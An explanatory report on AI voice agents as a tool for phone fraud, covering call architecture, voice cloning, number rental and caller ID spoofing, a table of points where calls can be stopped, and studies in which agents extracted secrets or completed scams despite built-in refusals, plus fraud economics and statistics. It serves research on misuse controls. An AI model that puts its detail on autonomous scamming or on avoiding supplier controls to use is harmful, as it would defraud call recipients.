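# AI voice agents and phone fraud as an early test of misuse controls

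## How does an AI voice agent make a phone call?

An AI voice agent is software that conducts a spoken conversation by itself. Most consist of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with speech recognition for input and speech generation for output, connected to a phone line. Businesses use them to take restaurant bookings and answer customers' questions. Criminals can use them for vishing (voice phishing), which means tricking someone over the phone into giving up money, access or information. Phone fraud and some of the defences against it are much older than the technology. Regulators, phone companies and the firms that sell synthetic voices have already tried a number of ways to stop the abuse. Their attempts are an early record of what happens when people try to control the misuse of an AI agent that almost anyone can deploy.

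### One call, step by step

A clinic that wants an AI agent to ring patients about their appointments first needs a phone line that software can use, which it rents from an internet phone company. The line runs on SIP, the protocol that sets up calls over the internet. OpenAI added SIP support to its speech service in August 2025 (*Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, 2025). According to an OpenAI developer guide, the clinic's program starts a call by sending a single web request with the agent's instructions, a choice of voice, the number to dial, the login for the phone line and the number to show on the patient's screen. The phone company puts the call through, and the program gets a notice when the phone rings and another when somebody answers. OpenAI has to enable outgoing calls for each organisation, and it limits ringing to three minutes and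 a connected call to two hours.

Once the patient says hello, the older design, called a "cascade", passes the sound through three programs in turn. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Salesforce, shows how to build one from ready-made parts. A speech recogniser receives the audio in 20-millisecond slices and turns it into text. When a small detector has measured 700 milliseconds of silence, the system treats the speaker's turn as over. The language model then receives the transcript, its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. A speech generator turns the reply into audio, which goes back over the phone line.

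If the reply depends on a fact or an action, the model first outputs a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then produces its answer. The tutorial's example is a hospital receptionist with five tools, including one that looks up free slots and one that books them. The same mechanism could be used outside hospitals, for example with a tool that searches the web for the name of somebody's employer.

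These stages are slow when each waits for the previous one to finish. Qiu and colleagues put transcription at about 400 milliseconds, the full reply at 800 and the speech at 400, for a total of 1.6 seconds. Overlapping the stages shortens the delay. The speech generator starts as soon as the model has finished its first sentence, and the listener hears that sentence while the model produces the rest. The total then falls to 0.9 seconds, with 400 milliseconds for transcription, 300 for the first sentence and 200 for its speech. Their own test came in at 755 milliseconds, but that figure seems to leave out both transcription and the wait for silence, because the three parts they list account for all of it (296 for the model's first output, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 for speech).

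People reply much faster in conversation than AI voice agents do. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, cite research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 milliseconds. They then timed three agents from the listener's end, using a program that played a Mexican haulier's recorded lines in 77 calls to each agent. Two of the agents were cascades, one built on the Pipecat framework and the other on LiveKit. The median wait for a proper answer was 2.6 seconds with the Pipecat agent and 3.1 seconds with the LiveKit agent, and a tool call added about a second. The tests left out the telephone network, which is unlikely to have shortened the waits.

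A pause that long is awkward and may make a listener suspicious. The cascades also got about 13% of spoken sums of money wrong and stopped talking at almost every "uh-huh" from the other speaker. In 5 of 30 calls, an "ok" spoken over the agent led to a registered agreement on the freight.

### Models that take in and produce speech directly

Newer models process speech directly instead of converting it to text first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the company's products moved from a cascade to a single model that takes in and produces audio, but still in strict turns. Next came a "full-duplex" model, which processes incoming sound while it is speaking. A caller can interrupt a full-duplex model, and the model can say "mhmm" while listening. Fewer hand-offs should mean less delay. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) points out that a model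 that works directly on sound also keeps information that a transcript loses.

The saving in time is smaller than the advertised figures suggest. OpenAI's published delay for GPT-Live is 0.8 seconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues, who used GPT-Live as their third agent, found that the listener waited 2.4 seconds, mostly because the sound also had to travel to OpenAI's service and back. The difference between that delay and the faster cascade's was not statistically significant. GPT-Live did handle the conversation better. It got under 3% of the amounts wrong, and in 15 calls it never treated a stray "ok" as a deal.

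An AI voice agent costs little to run. OpenAI opened GPT‑Live‑1 to developers in September 2026 at $0.05 a minute for the voice layer (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The phone line and the background model that does the harder reasoning cost extra. Other suppliers sell similar services. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a sales agent that runs on Google's Gemini without separate speech recognition or synthesis.

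The change also affects who could step in to stop misuse. A cascade may use three companies, one for each stage, and none of them necessarily has access to the whole call. With a direct speech model, one company handles the sound in both directions. OpenAI's safeguards in ChatGPT's voice mode can steer the model towards a safer answer while it is speaking, or end the conversation.

### Three kinds of call in a synthetic voice

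Discussions of "AI scam calls" tend to lump together calls that work quite differently.

The simplest kind of automated call plays a prerecorded message. Someone types a script, software reads it aloud in a synthetic voice, and a dialling program plays the recording to thousands of people. The recording cannot respond to anything they say. The calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice during the 2024 US primary elections were of this kind. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) gives them as an example of misuse.

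In a second kind of call, a human speaks or types the words and software delivers them in someone else's voice. Sun and colleagues distinguish two techniques. Voice conversion changes the voice in a person's speech but keeps the words. Voice cloning turns typed text into speech that imitates a particular person. With either technique, a human fraudster has to carry on the conversation, with one victim at a time. A 2019 fraud seems to have been this kind of call. Fraudsters used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to persuade a British energy company to transfer $243,000.

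An autonomous agent needs no human caller once the call has begun. ViKing, a research prototype for automated voice phishing (vishing), is one example. Only this kind of call can reach as many people as a recording while adapting to their replies as a live caller would. The agent also does not need a cloned voice, because a victim who expects a stranger from the bank's fraud department has no voice to compare it with.

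Which defences can work depends on these differences. A recording is identical on every call, so a phone company that has caught one copy can search for others, but this doesn't work on an agent that words each call differently. A firm that requires proof of consent before cloning a voice can stop an imitation of someone's grandson, but it has no reason to object to a stock voice reading a polite sentence about a suspicious payment.

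### What voice cloning needs

Cloning a voice used to require hours of studio recordings. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes a freely downloadable model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio and produces its first sound in about 97 milliseconds, fast enough for a live call. In November 2026 the company Zyphra described another freely downloadable cloning model, which runs in real time even on a laptop or a smartphone, in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). It was trained with reference clips of 1 to 60 seconds.

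An automatic test scored how closely the voices in pairs of clips matched, on a scale up to 100. Two genuine recordings of the same speaker averaged 73.8, and Zyphra's clones averaged 81.2 against the original. Because the developers tuned the model partly on this score, the higher average does not mean the clones sound more real than recordings, and the test did not measure whether they would fool a relative. But a few seconds of audio from a video or voicemail greeting are now enough to attempt this kind of deception, and anyone who runs such a model at home needs no supplier's permission. OpenAI, by contrast, restricts ChatGPT's voice mode to preset voices and makes developers apply for custom ones.

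### Renting a number, and faking one

The agent's speech has to enter the phone network to reach a victim, and internet telephony has made that easy from anywhere in the world. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated calls in 65 countries, notes that calls are cheap and unanswered ones cost nothing.

Phone numbers are also easy to get. In the United States, a central administrator assigns them to phone companies, which may pass them on to a chain of resellers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, tried to measure this trade in March 2026. More than 1,860 internet phone companies report subscribers to it, but only 133 had its permission to get numbers directly. The FCC (2026) also reported that most of its investigations into robocalls (calls that a machine dials, or that use an artificial or prerecorded voice) involved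 resold numbers. Some providers offer numbers on short "trials", so a caller can use each one once or twice and drop it before spam filters flag it. A task force of US states counted 4.5 billion calls from one operation in less than two years. The operation used 474.8 million different numbers, 72% of them for a single call.

A caller who rents a number, even briefly, has a right to display it. Caller ID spoofing means displaying a number that belongs to somebody else, or to nobody. It is possible because the calling side supplies the displayed number. Altwlkany and colleagues explain that neither SS7, the signalling system of the traditional network, nor SIP has any built-in check on it. The designers assumed that only trusted phone companies would connect to one another. In *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (2014), Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig warned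 that linking the internet to the old network had given impostors cheap new tools. Landlines, mobile phones and internet phones all remain vulnerable, according to *CallShield* (2026), a paper on verifying callers, even though many phone companies now sign caller ID digitally under a system called STIR/SHAKEN.

The route of a call makes checking harder. A call enters the network through a company called the originating provider, which often has no direct link to the company that serves the person at the other end. The call then travels through carriers in between, perhaps in several countries. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) gives the example of a call that starts on an internet link and ends on older equipment.

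### Lawful uses

Blocking every synthetic voice would do a lot of damage, though the rule would be simple to write. OpenAI's customers use its voice models to take food orders, answer support calls and book patients' appointments. The haulage negotiator that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested is meant to phone carriers in real business when half an hour of haggling over WhatsApp has produced no agreement. Schools use robocalls to announce closures, and authorities use them to send safety warnings. Some disabled people can speak only through a synthetic voice. The FCC's March 2026 proposal for stricter rules on resold numbers would exempt certain relay services, which help people with hearing or speech disabilities make calls, on the grounds that these services already verify their users.

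Legitimate callers also use practices that look suspicious. In a survey of 300 business leaders that the FCC cites, 60% changed their outgoing numbers several times a month. Some legitimate callers do this because they believe spam filters have labelled them by mistake. A company that displays its main switchboard number on calls from a different line is also technically using the same method as a spoofer.

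### Where someone could stop the call

A control point is a place in the chain from the AI model to the victim's money where someone could stop a harmful call. In order, they are:

| Control point | What is visible there | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The agent's instructions and its side of the conversation | The account, or a harmful reply |
| Voice provider | The voice sample and the script | To clone the voice or generate the speech |
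| Agent platform | Instructions, voice, call list and often recordings | The customer or the whole campaign |
| Originating provider | The paying customer, the caller ID, and the number and length of calls | The customer, the caller ID or the calls |
| Carriers in between | The neighbouring carrier and its pattern of traffic | Traffic from that neighbour |
| Receiving carrier | The incoming caller ID and its own subscribers' complaints | To connect the call without a warning, or at all |
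| Handset | The caller ID and, with suitable software, the sound | To ring |
| Person called | What the caller says and asks for | To answer, to believe or to pay |
| Bank | The payment, its destination and the customer's habits | To send the money, or to send it at once |

Each party on this list sees only part of the fraud. The model developer may be able to read a fraudulent script without knowing whose number will appear on the victim's screen. The originating provider knows the number and the customer but does not normally listen to the call. The bank sees an unusual transfer but may not know that its customer is on the phone.

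A determined caller can also avoid the first three control points (the developer, voice provider and platform) by running an open language model and a downloaded voice model on a private computer and connecting them with a free framework such as Pipecat. The originating provider is the first company that such a caller cannot avoid.

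## Can a voice agent carry out a scam by itself?

A scam caller has to talk somebody into giving something up and, in many frauds, then has to use it, for example by logging in to a bank account and moving the money while the victim is still on the line. Researchers have shown that an agent can do each part some of the time, but they have mostly tested the parts separately. The two main experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024 that are now well out of date.

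### Getting information out of people

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a prototype agent built from services that anyone could rent: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for the conversation, Google's speech recogniser, stock voices from ElevenLabs and phone lines from Twilio. The code was about 1,000 lines long. An operator supplies a phone number, the victim's name and a character to play. The agent then runs the call on its own, including deciding when to hang up.

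Because the researchers could not ethically try this on real victims, they recruited 240 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each to play the secretary of an invented company. Each participant had a sheet of public and sensitive company information and took three calls. Two were harmless, such as one from a courier asking for the address. In the other, the agent posed as a business partner who wanted the chief executive's direct number, an IT specialist who wanted the secretary's password, or a personnel officer who wanted a social security number. Nobody told the participants that the callers were machines.

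There were four groups of 60, and each group got a stronger warning than the one before.

| Instructions to the group | Disclosed the sensitive item |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also: do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also: examples of what counts as sensitive, such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also: the company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

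Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) gave the agent the information it requested. The chief executive's number was the easiest to get, with 49 successes in 80 attempts, compared with 40 for the social security number and 35 for the password. Of the 116 participants who withheld the information, 48 offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email instead of flatly refusing, and the agent stopped trying.

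The 77% figure is weak evidence about real secretaries, because the secrets were fictional, participants lost nothing by giving them away, and their job was to be helpful to callers. The researchers also left out 20 people whose calls went to an answering machine and 11 who didn't finish the calls or the questionnaires, although a real scammer fails when a target doesn't pick up or hangs up halfway. The fall from 77% to 33% is more informative than either figure, because all four groups had the same artificial set-up and only the warning changed. Warnings more than halved the agent's success rate, but it still succeeded with a third of the group.

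A more important gap for this question is that Figueiredo and colleagues had no human callers for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the result was due to the agent and how much to the situation. The agent conversed awkwardly. In a quarter of the calls it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply, and it sometimes talked over people. Afterwards, 82% of participants said they had noticed early on that it was a machine. Since 52% disclosed the information, at least a third of all participants both reported noticing this and disclosed the information.

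### Using what the victim gives away

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether a voice agent could carry out a scam by itself. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation, to tools for operating a web browser and gave it instructions for five common scams. A researcher played a credulous victim. The agent had to get the victim's login details, enter them on the real website, ask for the security code that the site sent to the victim's phone, and complete the scam. A bank transfer counted as a success only if the money had actually moved.

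The times and costs below are for successful runs only.

| Scam | Successes in 5 runs | Browser actions | Length of call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Posing as the tax office to get a gift card | 1 | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |
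| Transferring money at Bank of America | 1 | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |

That makes 9 successes in 25 runs, or 36%. With so few runs, the true rate could be very different. Treating all 25 as attempts at one task gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. For a single scam that succeeded once in five runs, the interval runs from below 1% to 72%. The table therefore can't show that robbing a bank account is harder than stealing an Instagram login, although the number of steps suggests that it is.

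In many of the failures, the agent misheard a username or password and then carried out the remaining steps correctly. ViKing similarly often interrupted people before they had finished spelling something out. On the bank's website, the agent had more trouble with the pages themselves. Even in the one transfer that went through, it had to retry five failed steps, including the search for the recipient and the amount.

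Newer models are better at hearing spoken details correctly. GPT-Live seldom misheard a sum of money in the haulage tests, though sums are easier to hear correctly than passwords. A rerun of the five scams today would probably give a much higher figure than the 36% from 2024, so that result is best read as a lower bound.

This result is a lower bound only on how well an agent can carry out the mechanical steps of a scam. Fang and colleagues make no claim about persuasion, and in the bank call they transcribed, the victim's only resistance was to ask "What?" before reading out the username and password. The refusals developers had built into the models did not prevent the runs in either study.

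### Calls to people who had not volunteered

At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, teams phone unwitting employees from a soundproof booth to see how much information they can get, while hundreds of people watch. The contest, described in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024), has run in some form for more than a decade. In August 2024 the organisers added a match between humans and AI agents.

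Perry Carpenter, who built the agents, works for KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. According to Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, each side had 22 minutes, and the agents achieved 17 objectives to the humans' 12. The humans still won, by 1,500 points to 1,450, because their opening pretext got them the more valuable items early. Carpenter reports that nobody the agents called hesitated. Stephanie Carruthers, one of the two human contestants, told Kosinski in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that the bot did "fantastic" and had even talked people into visiting particular websites.

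This was one short session, and both accounts of it come from security companies. But it avoided the worst problem of the ViKing study, because the people who answered had real jobs and did not know they were in a contest.

A later DEF CON contest was for agents only. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winning team's account, says five teams sent agents to call real people at assigned companies. The winners used a commercial calling platform meant for customer support. One of their agents got a person to open a phishing address and read back an error code, but DirectDefense gives no success rate. The rules barred the operators from speaking during calls, so the agent handled the conversation alone, but people chose whom to call and what story to tell. The operators could watch the calls, and the team had built a control panel for choosing targets and switching between three agent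 personalities.

Professional testers have started to work this way too. The speaker in ONE Conference's *Vishing At Scale* personally made more than a thousand vishing calls and now runs automated agents against large companies and government bodies that want to test their staff. According to its summary, the talk covers where agents do better and "where humans still win", but the summary gives no figures.

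The best comparison of AI and human callers on real calls, with real money at stake, comes from lawful debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both to chase late payments. The lender took a random sample of newly overdue debts and assigned half to AI callers for the first five days and half to humans from the start. By the fifth day, the share of the overdue balance collected was 12 percentage points lower for the AI callers than for the humans.

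Borrowers who spoke to an AI caller were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to follow through. The researchers suspect that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine. After humans took over, the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 and barely narrowed for the rest of the year.

It is hard to say how much of this still holds. The AI callers improved most in a 2021 upgrade, before ChatGPT existed, and were crude by today's standards. A debtor who knows exactly who is calling and why is also in a different position from someone who believes the bank is trying to rescue their savings. But when compliance cost people money, the human callers did much better than the AI callers. That is a reason not to read too much into role-play, where people lose nothing by giving away an imaginary password.

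### How persuasive are newer models?

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested more recent voices on 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five scams, 16.5% answered yes or "unsure", according to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. A routine call about a MasterCard account did badly. A cloned voice of the listener's sister in distress was the most effective, at 36.1%, and a human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%.

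The best AI voices scored about as well as human ones in many of the comparisons. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than whether the caller seemed human. That fits ViKing, where many people recognised the machine and answered anyway. It fits less well with an older experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, in which an AI caller offering loan renewals was 80% less successful when it began by saying it was an AI. Perhaps people react differently when they suspect a caller is an AI than when they are told.

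All of these findings concern voices and scripts, not conversation. What people say they would do after hearing a recording is weak evidence of what they would do on a real call, and an answer of "unsure" doesn't show that someone would pay.

The strongest evidence on conversation comes from text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. On questions of British policy, AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and stood to win up to £1,000. The researchers also tested donations by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift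 by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead over human debaters would probably disappear on the phone. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to zero. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and an AI that types instantly can fit in three times as many. On a call, both sides talk at about the same speed. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say, and most people would interrupt or hang up.

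That would make a voice agent about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, which is more persuasive than a scammer needs to be. It is worse for potential victims that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people's sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later, but that is too late to protect someone from a scam.

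In smaller studies of fraud by text, AI did at least as well as people. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports that 54% of recipients clicked the link in AI-written phishing emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied how romance scams slowly build trust. Its 22 participants chatted for seven days with a human operator and a language model, both following the same instructions, and trusted the model more.

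The research lacks a trial in which a current voice agent and human callers use the same script to phone people who don't expect the call. Such a trial is feasible. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, which predates current voice agents, describes a simulated phone scam in which researchers varied one feature of the call at a time.

### What a scam call costs and earns

A voice agent can be worth using even if it is worse at scamming than a human. A scammer's expected profit on a conversation is the chance of success times the amount stolen, minus the cost of the conversation. The following example uses this formula to compare an agent with a human caller. Most of the inputs are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

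- Each conversation lasts three minutes, about as long as the bank transfer in the test by Fang and colleagues. Unanswered calls cost nothing.
- The agent costs 10 cents a minute. Half of that is OpenAI's September 2026 price for the voice layer. The other half is an assumption, and covers the phone line and the background model.
- A human caller has ten conversations an hour and earns either $3 or $20 an hour. The phone line costs a cent a minute. All of these are assumptions.
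- The human gets money from 1% of the people who answer, and the agent from 0.5%. Both rates are assumptions. The agent's is lower because human debt collectors did better than machines.
- Each success brings in $500, which is also an assumption.

| | Agent | Human at $3 an hour | Human at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $0.30 | $0.33 | $2.03 |
| Average takings per conversation | $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
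| Profit per conversation | $2.20 | $4.67 | $2.97 |
| Cost per success | $60 | $33 | $203 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.41% |

On these numbers the human earns more per conversation, even when paid $20 an hour, and a badly paid human costs hardly more than the agent, so the case for automation has to rest on volume. With an agent, a gang can hold a hundred conversations at once over a hundred phone lines, without having to recruit, find space for and manage a hundred people, any of whom might go to the police. At ten conversations an hour on each line, the agent would make $2,200 an hour, as much as about 47 of the $3 callers.

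The break-even row depends on the fewest guesses because it leaves out the assumed success rates. At US wages, a human caller has to succeed about once in 250 conversations to break even, while the agent can fail more than 1,600 times for each success. A fraud that succeeds too rarely to be worth a person's time might therefore still be profitable with an agent.

The published cost estimates also depend heavily on the success rate. A malicious ViKing call cost about $0.39 on average, nearly three quarters of it for the synthetic voice. Figueiredo and colleagues divided the cost by their success rates of 77% and 33% to get $0.50 to $1.16 per success. At the 0.5% success rate assumed here, each success would cost $77, which is still cheap if the victim loses $500.

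Evidence from lawful businesses is mixed. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial of a sales agent that chats by text on shopping and travel websites. Of the visitors it chatted with, 11.26% became buyers, compared with 11.20% for the sites' own staff, and each conversation cost 1.8% as much. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent. In the Chinese debt study, AI callers were less cost-effective than humans even after Choi and colleagues subtracted salaries, except on small debts, where they matched humans.

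The difference may matter less to a criminal than to a lender. A lender has a fixed list of debtors and loses money whenever a clumsy caller puts one off, while a scammer who can dial millions of numbers can still succeed if most of the calls fail.

The July 2026 study of recorded scams, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives a more cautious estimate of profit. It estimates that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while an agent with one of the better AI voices would make $1 to $3. Building the system would take an estimated 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120, and an agent using ElevenLabs voices would need 226 days of non-stop calling to earn that back. That works out to about $3 an hour, which is the profit from one line. A hundred lines running at once would cover the development cost in a little over two days, provided that the phone companies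 kept carrying the calls.

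## How much phone fraud uses synthetic voices?

Nobody has a reliable count of phone frauds that use synthetic voices. About one in 45 internet-crime complaints in the FBI's 2025 figures mentions AI of any kind, and the figures don't show how many of those involve a synthetic voice. Individual cases are easier to document, although often the only evidence of cloning is that the person who answered thought they recognized the voice.

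### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public about online crime, including phone fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints received in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) were tagged "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

A complaint gets the AI tag if it mentions AI at all, so the tag covers fake profiles, AI-written emails and videos of celebrities as well as voices. It would also cover a complaint about a non-existent "AI trading robot", even if humans did all the talking. Investment fraud made up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-tagged losses. The FBI's examples of AI in such fraud are mass-produced chat messages and the faked voices and faces of celebrities and chief executives.

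The figures for separate types of crime are more useful here, because some types depend on phone calls more than others.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and false relatives | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
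| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Scam call centres have traditionally run tech support and government impersonation scams, and about 1% of complaints about these scams mention AI. For "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, the FBI reports losses of just over $5 million. That figure may include distress calls made without AI. Even if all the calls used cloned voices, they would account for about 0.02% of the total losses in the FBI's report.

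The percentages in the table may be too low. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, but the AI complaints listed by type add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 fewer than the total reported for AI. If the missing complaints are spread across crime types like the rest, the true percentages are about 1.7 times as high. If the smaller total is correct, AI complaints are 1.3% of all complaints, not 2.2%. The figures also can't show whether AI fraud is growing, because the report's comparison tables for older victims mark the AI tag as not recorded in 2023 and 2024.

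The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps its own database of fraud reports. The FTC (2026) put reported losses to all fraud in 2025 at about $16 billion. Impostor scams, in which someone poses as, for example, a bank or a government agency, accounted for $3.5 billion of that.

Much of this is not phone fraud. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, and an FTC (2026) consumer alert attributes the rise partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, scammers most often made contact by text message, while the largest losses came from scams on social media. Those losses were more than $2.1 billion (Quartz, 2026). ABC15 reports that phone calls were the costliest form of contact only for people aged 80 and over. None of these totals separates synthetic voices from human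 ones.

### Why the true share could be higher or lower

Most victims cannot check whether the voice they heard was synthetic. Someone who hears a few sobbed words on a bad line may mistake a good mimic, or a recording of a stranger, for their daughter. People who have lost money may also find it easier to believe that the imitation was perfect. These mistakes make AI fraud look more common than it is.

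Victims can also fail to notice that a voice is synthetic, especially if it is a stock voice that doesn't imitate anyone they know. Most participants in the ViKing experiment noticed that they were talking to a machine, but newer agents are better at conversation. In the FBI's data, people aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.2% for all ages. Scammers may use AI less often on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

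Many victims never report the crime. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults from a panel of randomly selected members. Only 13% of the scams they described had reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. This under-reporting can distort the AI share in official figures because the reporting rate depends heavily on the money lost. Reports reached federal agencies for 20% of the scams that cost $2,000 or more and 3% of those that cost less than $125. An AI agent has the greatest advantage over a paid caller in small, frequent thefts, which official figures would be especially likely to miss.

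Gallup also asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person). Respondents said yes for 12% of the 472 scams that they or their households had suffered in 2025, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. This is more than five times the FBI's share. One likely reason is that Gallup asked everyone directly, while the FBI's tag depends on what complainants happened to write.

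The 12% covers any use of AI, not only synthetic voices. A phone call started 15% of the scams and played some part in 45%. If AI was equally common in scams with and without a call, about 5% of the scams involved both, and in some of those the AI would have been a photograph or a written message.

To count synthetic-voice scams without relying on victims' accounts, researchers would need recordings of a random sample of scam calls and a reliable test for synthetic speech.

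### Four cases

One morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played a voice that sobbed, apologised and told her "I love you, mom". Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work the whole time. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) presents the cloning as a fact, but it is only suspected, because the article's evidence is that Del Mastro believed the voice was her daughter's, and the police are still investigating. The man gave the orders himself, so the scam needed at most a few seconds of synthetic speech.

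In February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of the country's richest business people for money, supposedly to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which police later froze in a Dutch bank account. This case too counts as suspected voice cloning, because the public evidence is again how the voice sounded to the people who answered. Cloning is plausible, since a minister's speeches provide hours of audio to copy.

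A few months later, somebody set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two. A State Department cable, which *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025, attributed the voice to AI. The cable's attribution is stronger evidence than a listener's impression, and a voicemail, unlike an unrecorded call, can be replayed and analysed. In May 2025 and again in December, the FBI publicly warned about people impersonating senior US officials.

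The largest theft of the four took place on a video call. In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The worker had suspected a phishing attempt until the others appeared on screen. Arshad reports that, according to the Hong Kong police, all the colleagues on the call were deepfakes. This is good evidence that the fraudsters used AI, but the pictures may have mattered as much as the voices, and the case does not belong in a count of phone fraud.

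Del Mastro's caller was a man who used a recording. The Rubio voicemails were also one-way recordings, and no evidence has emerged that an autonomous agent ran the conversation in either the Italian case or the Arup theft.

### Do criminals use autonomous agents?

The most specific claim is about ShinyHunters, a gang that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. In *ShinyHunters Calling*, a report from the security company EclecticIQ, Büyükkaya (2025) states that the gang automated calls using Vapi and Bland, two platforms that sell ready-made calling agents to businesses. Customers can choose an agent's accent and set up branches for the conversation, and the language model generates replies when the other person departs from the script.

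The report supports this claim with a diagram of how such a call works and screenshots of Bland's own product. It includes no transcript of an AI call and does not link any particular theft to one. Other evidence in the report points to human callers. The gang's leader wrote on Telegram that members of another group, Scattered Spider, made all its phishing calls. The leader also recruited people who had already proved their skill on the phone. A gang with a reliable agent would have less need to search for talented callers, although the recruits could also have used agents.

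Some of the automation that Büyükkaya describes is much simpler. In a "press-one" service, the victim hears a recorded request to press 1, and doing so starts a prepared routine for capturing login details. Criminals run these services through Telegram bots and place the calls over Google Voice or other internet phone services.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated break-ins from the same wave of attacks. Callers posing as IT staff persuaded employees to connect an attacker-controlled program to their company's customer database. Voice phishing began 11% of the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), second only to software vulnerabilities at 32%. Mandiant says such interactive methods involve "a live person steering the conversation". It found that attackers were using AI more, especially early in an attack, but did not consider AI the direct cause of 2025's breaches.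 A Mandiant executive told CyberScoop that this kind of attack takes time and skill at impersonation, particularly when the target is an IT help desk.

Mandiant's evidence on how companies were breached is better than EclecticIQ's because it comes from more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025. But it covers companies that called in expensive help, and is of little use for understanding frauds against individuals.

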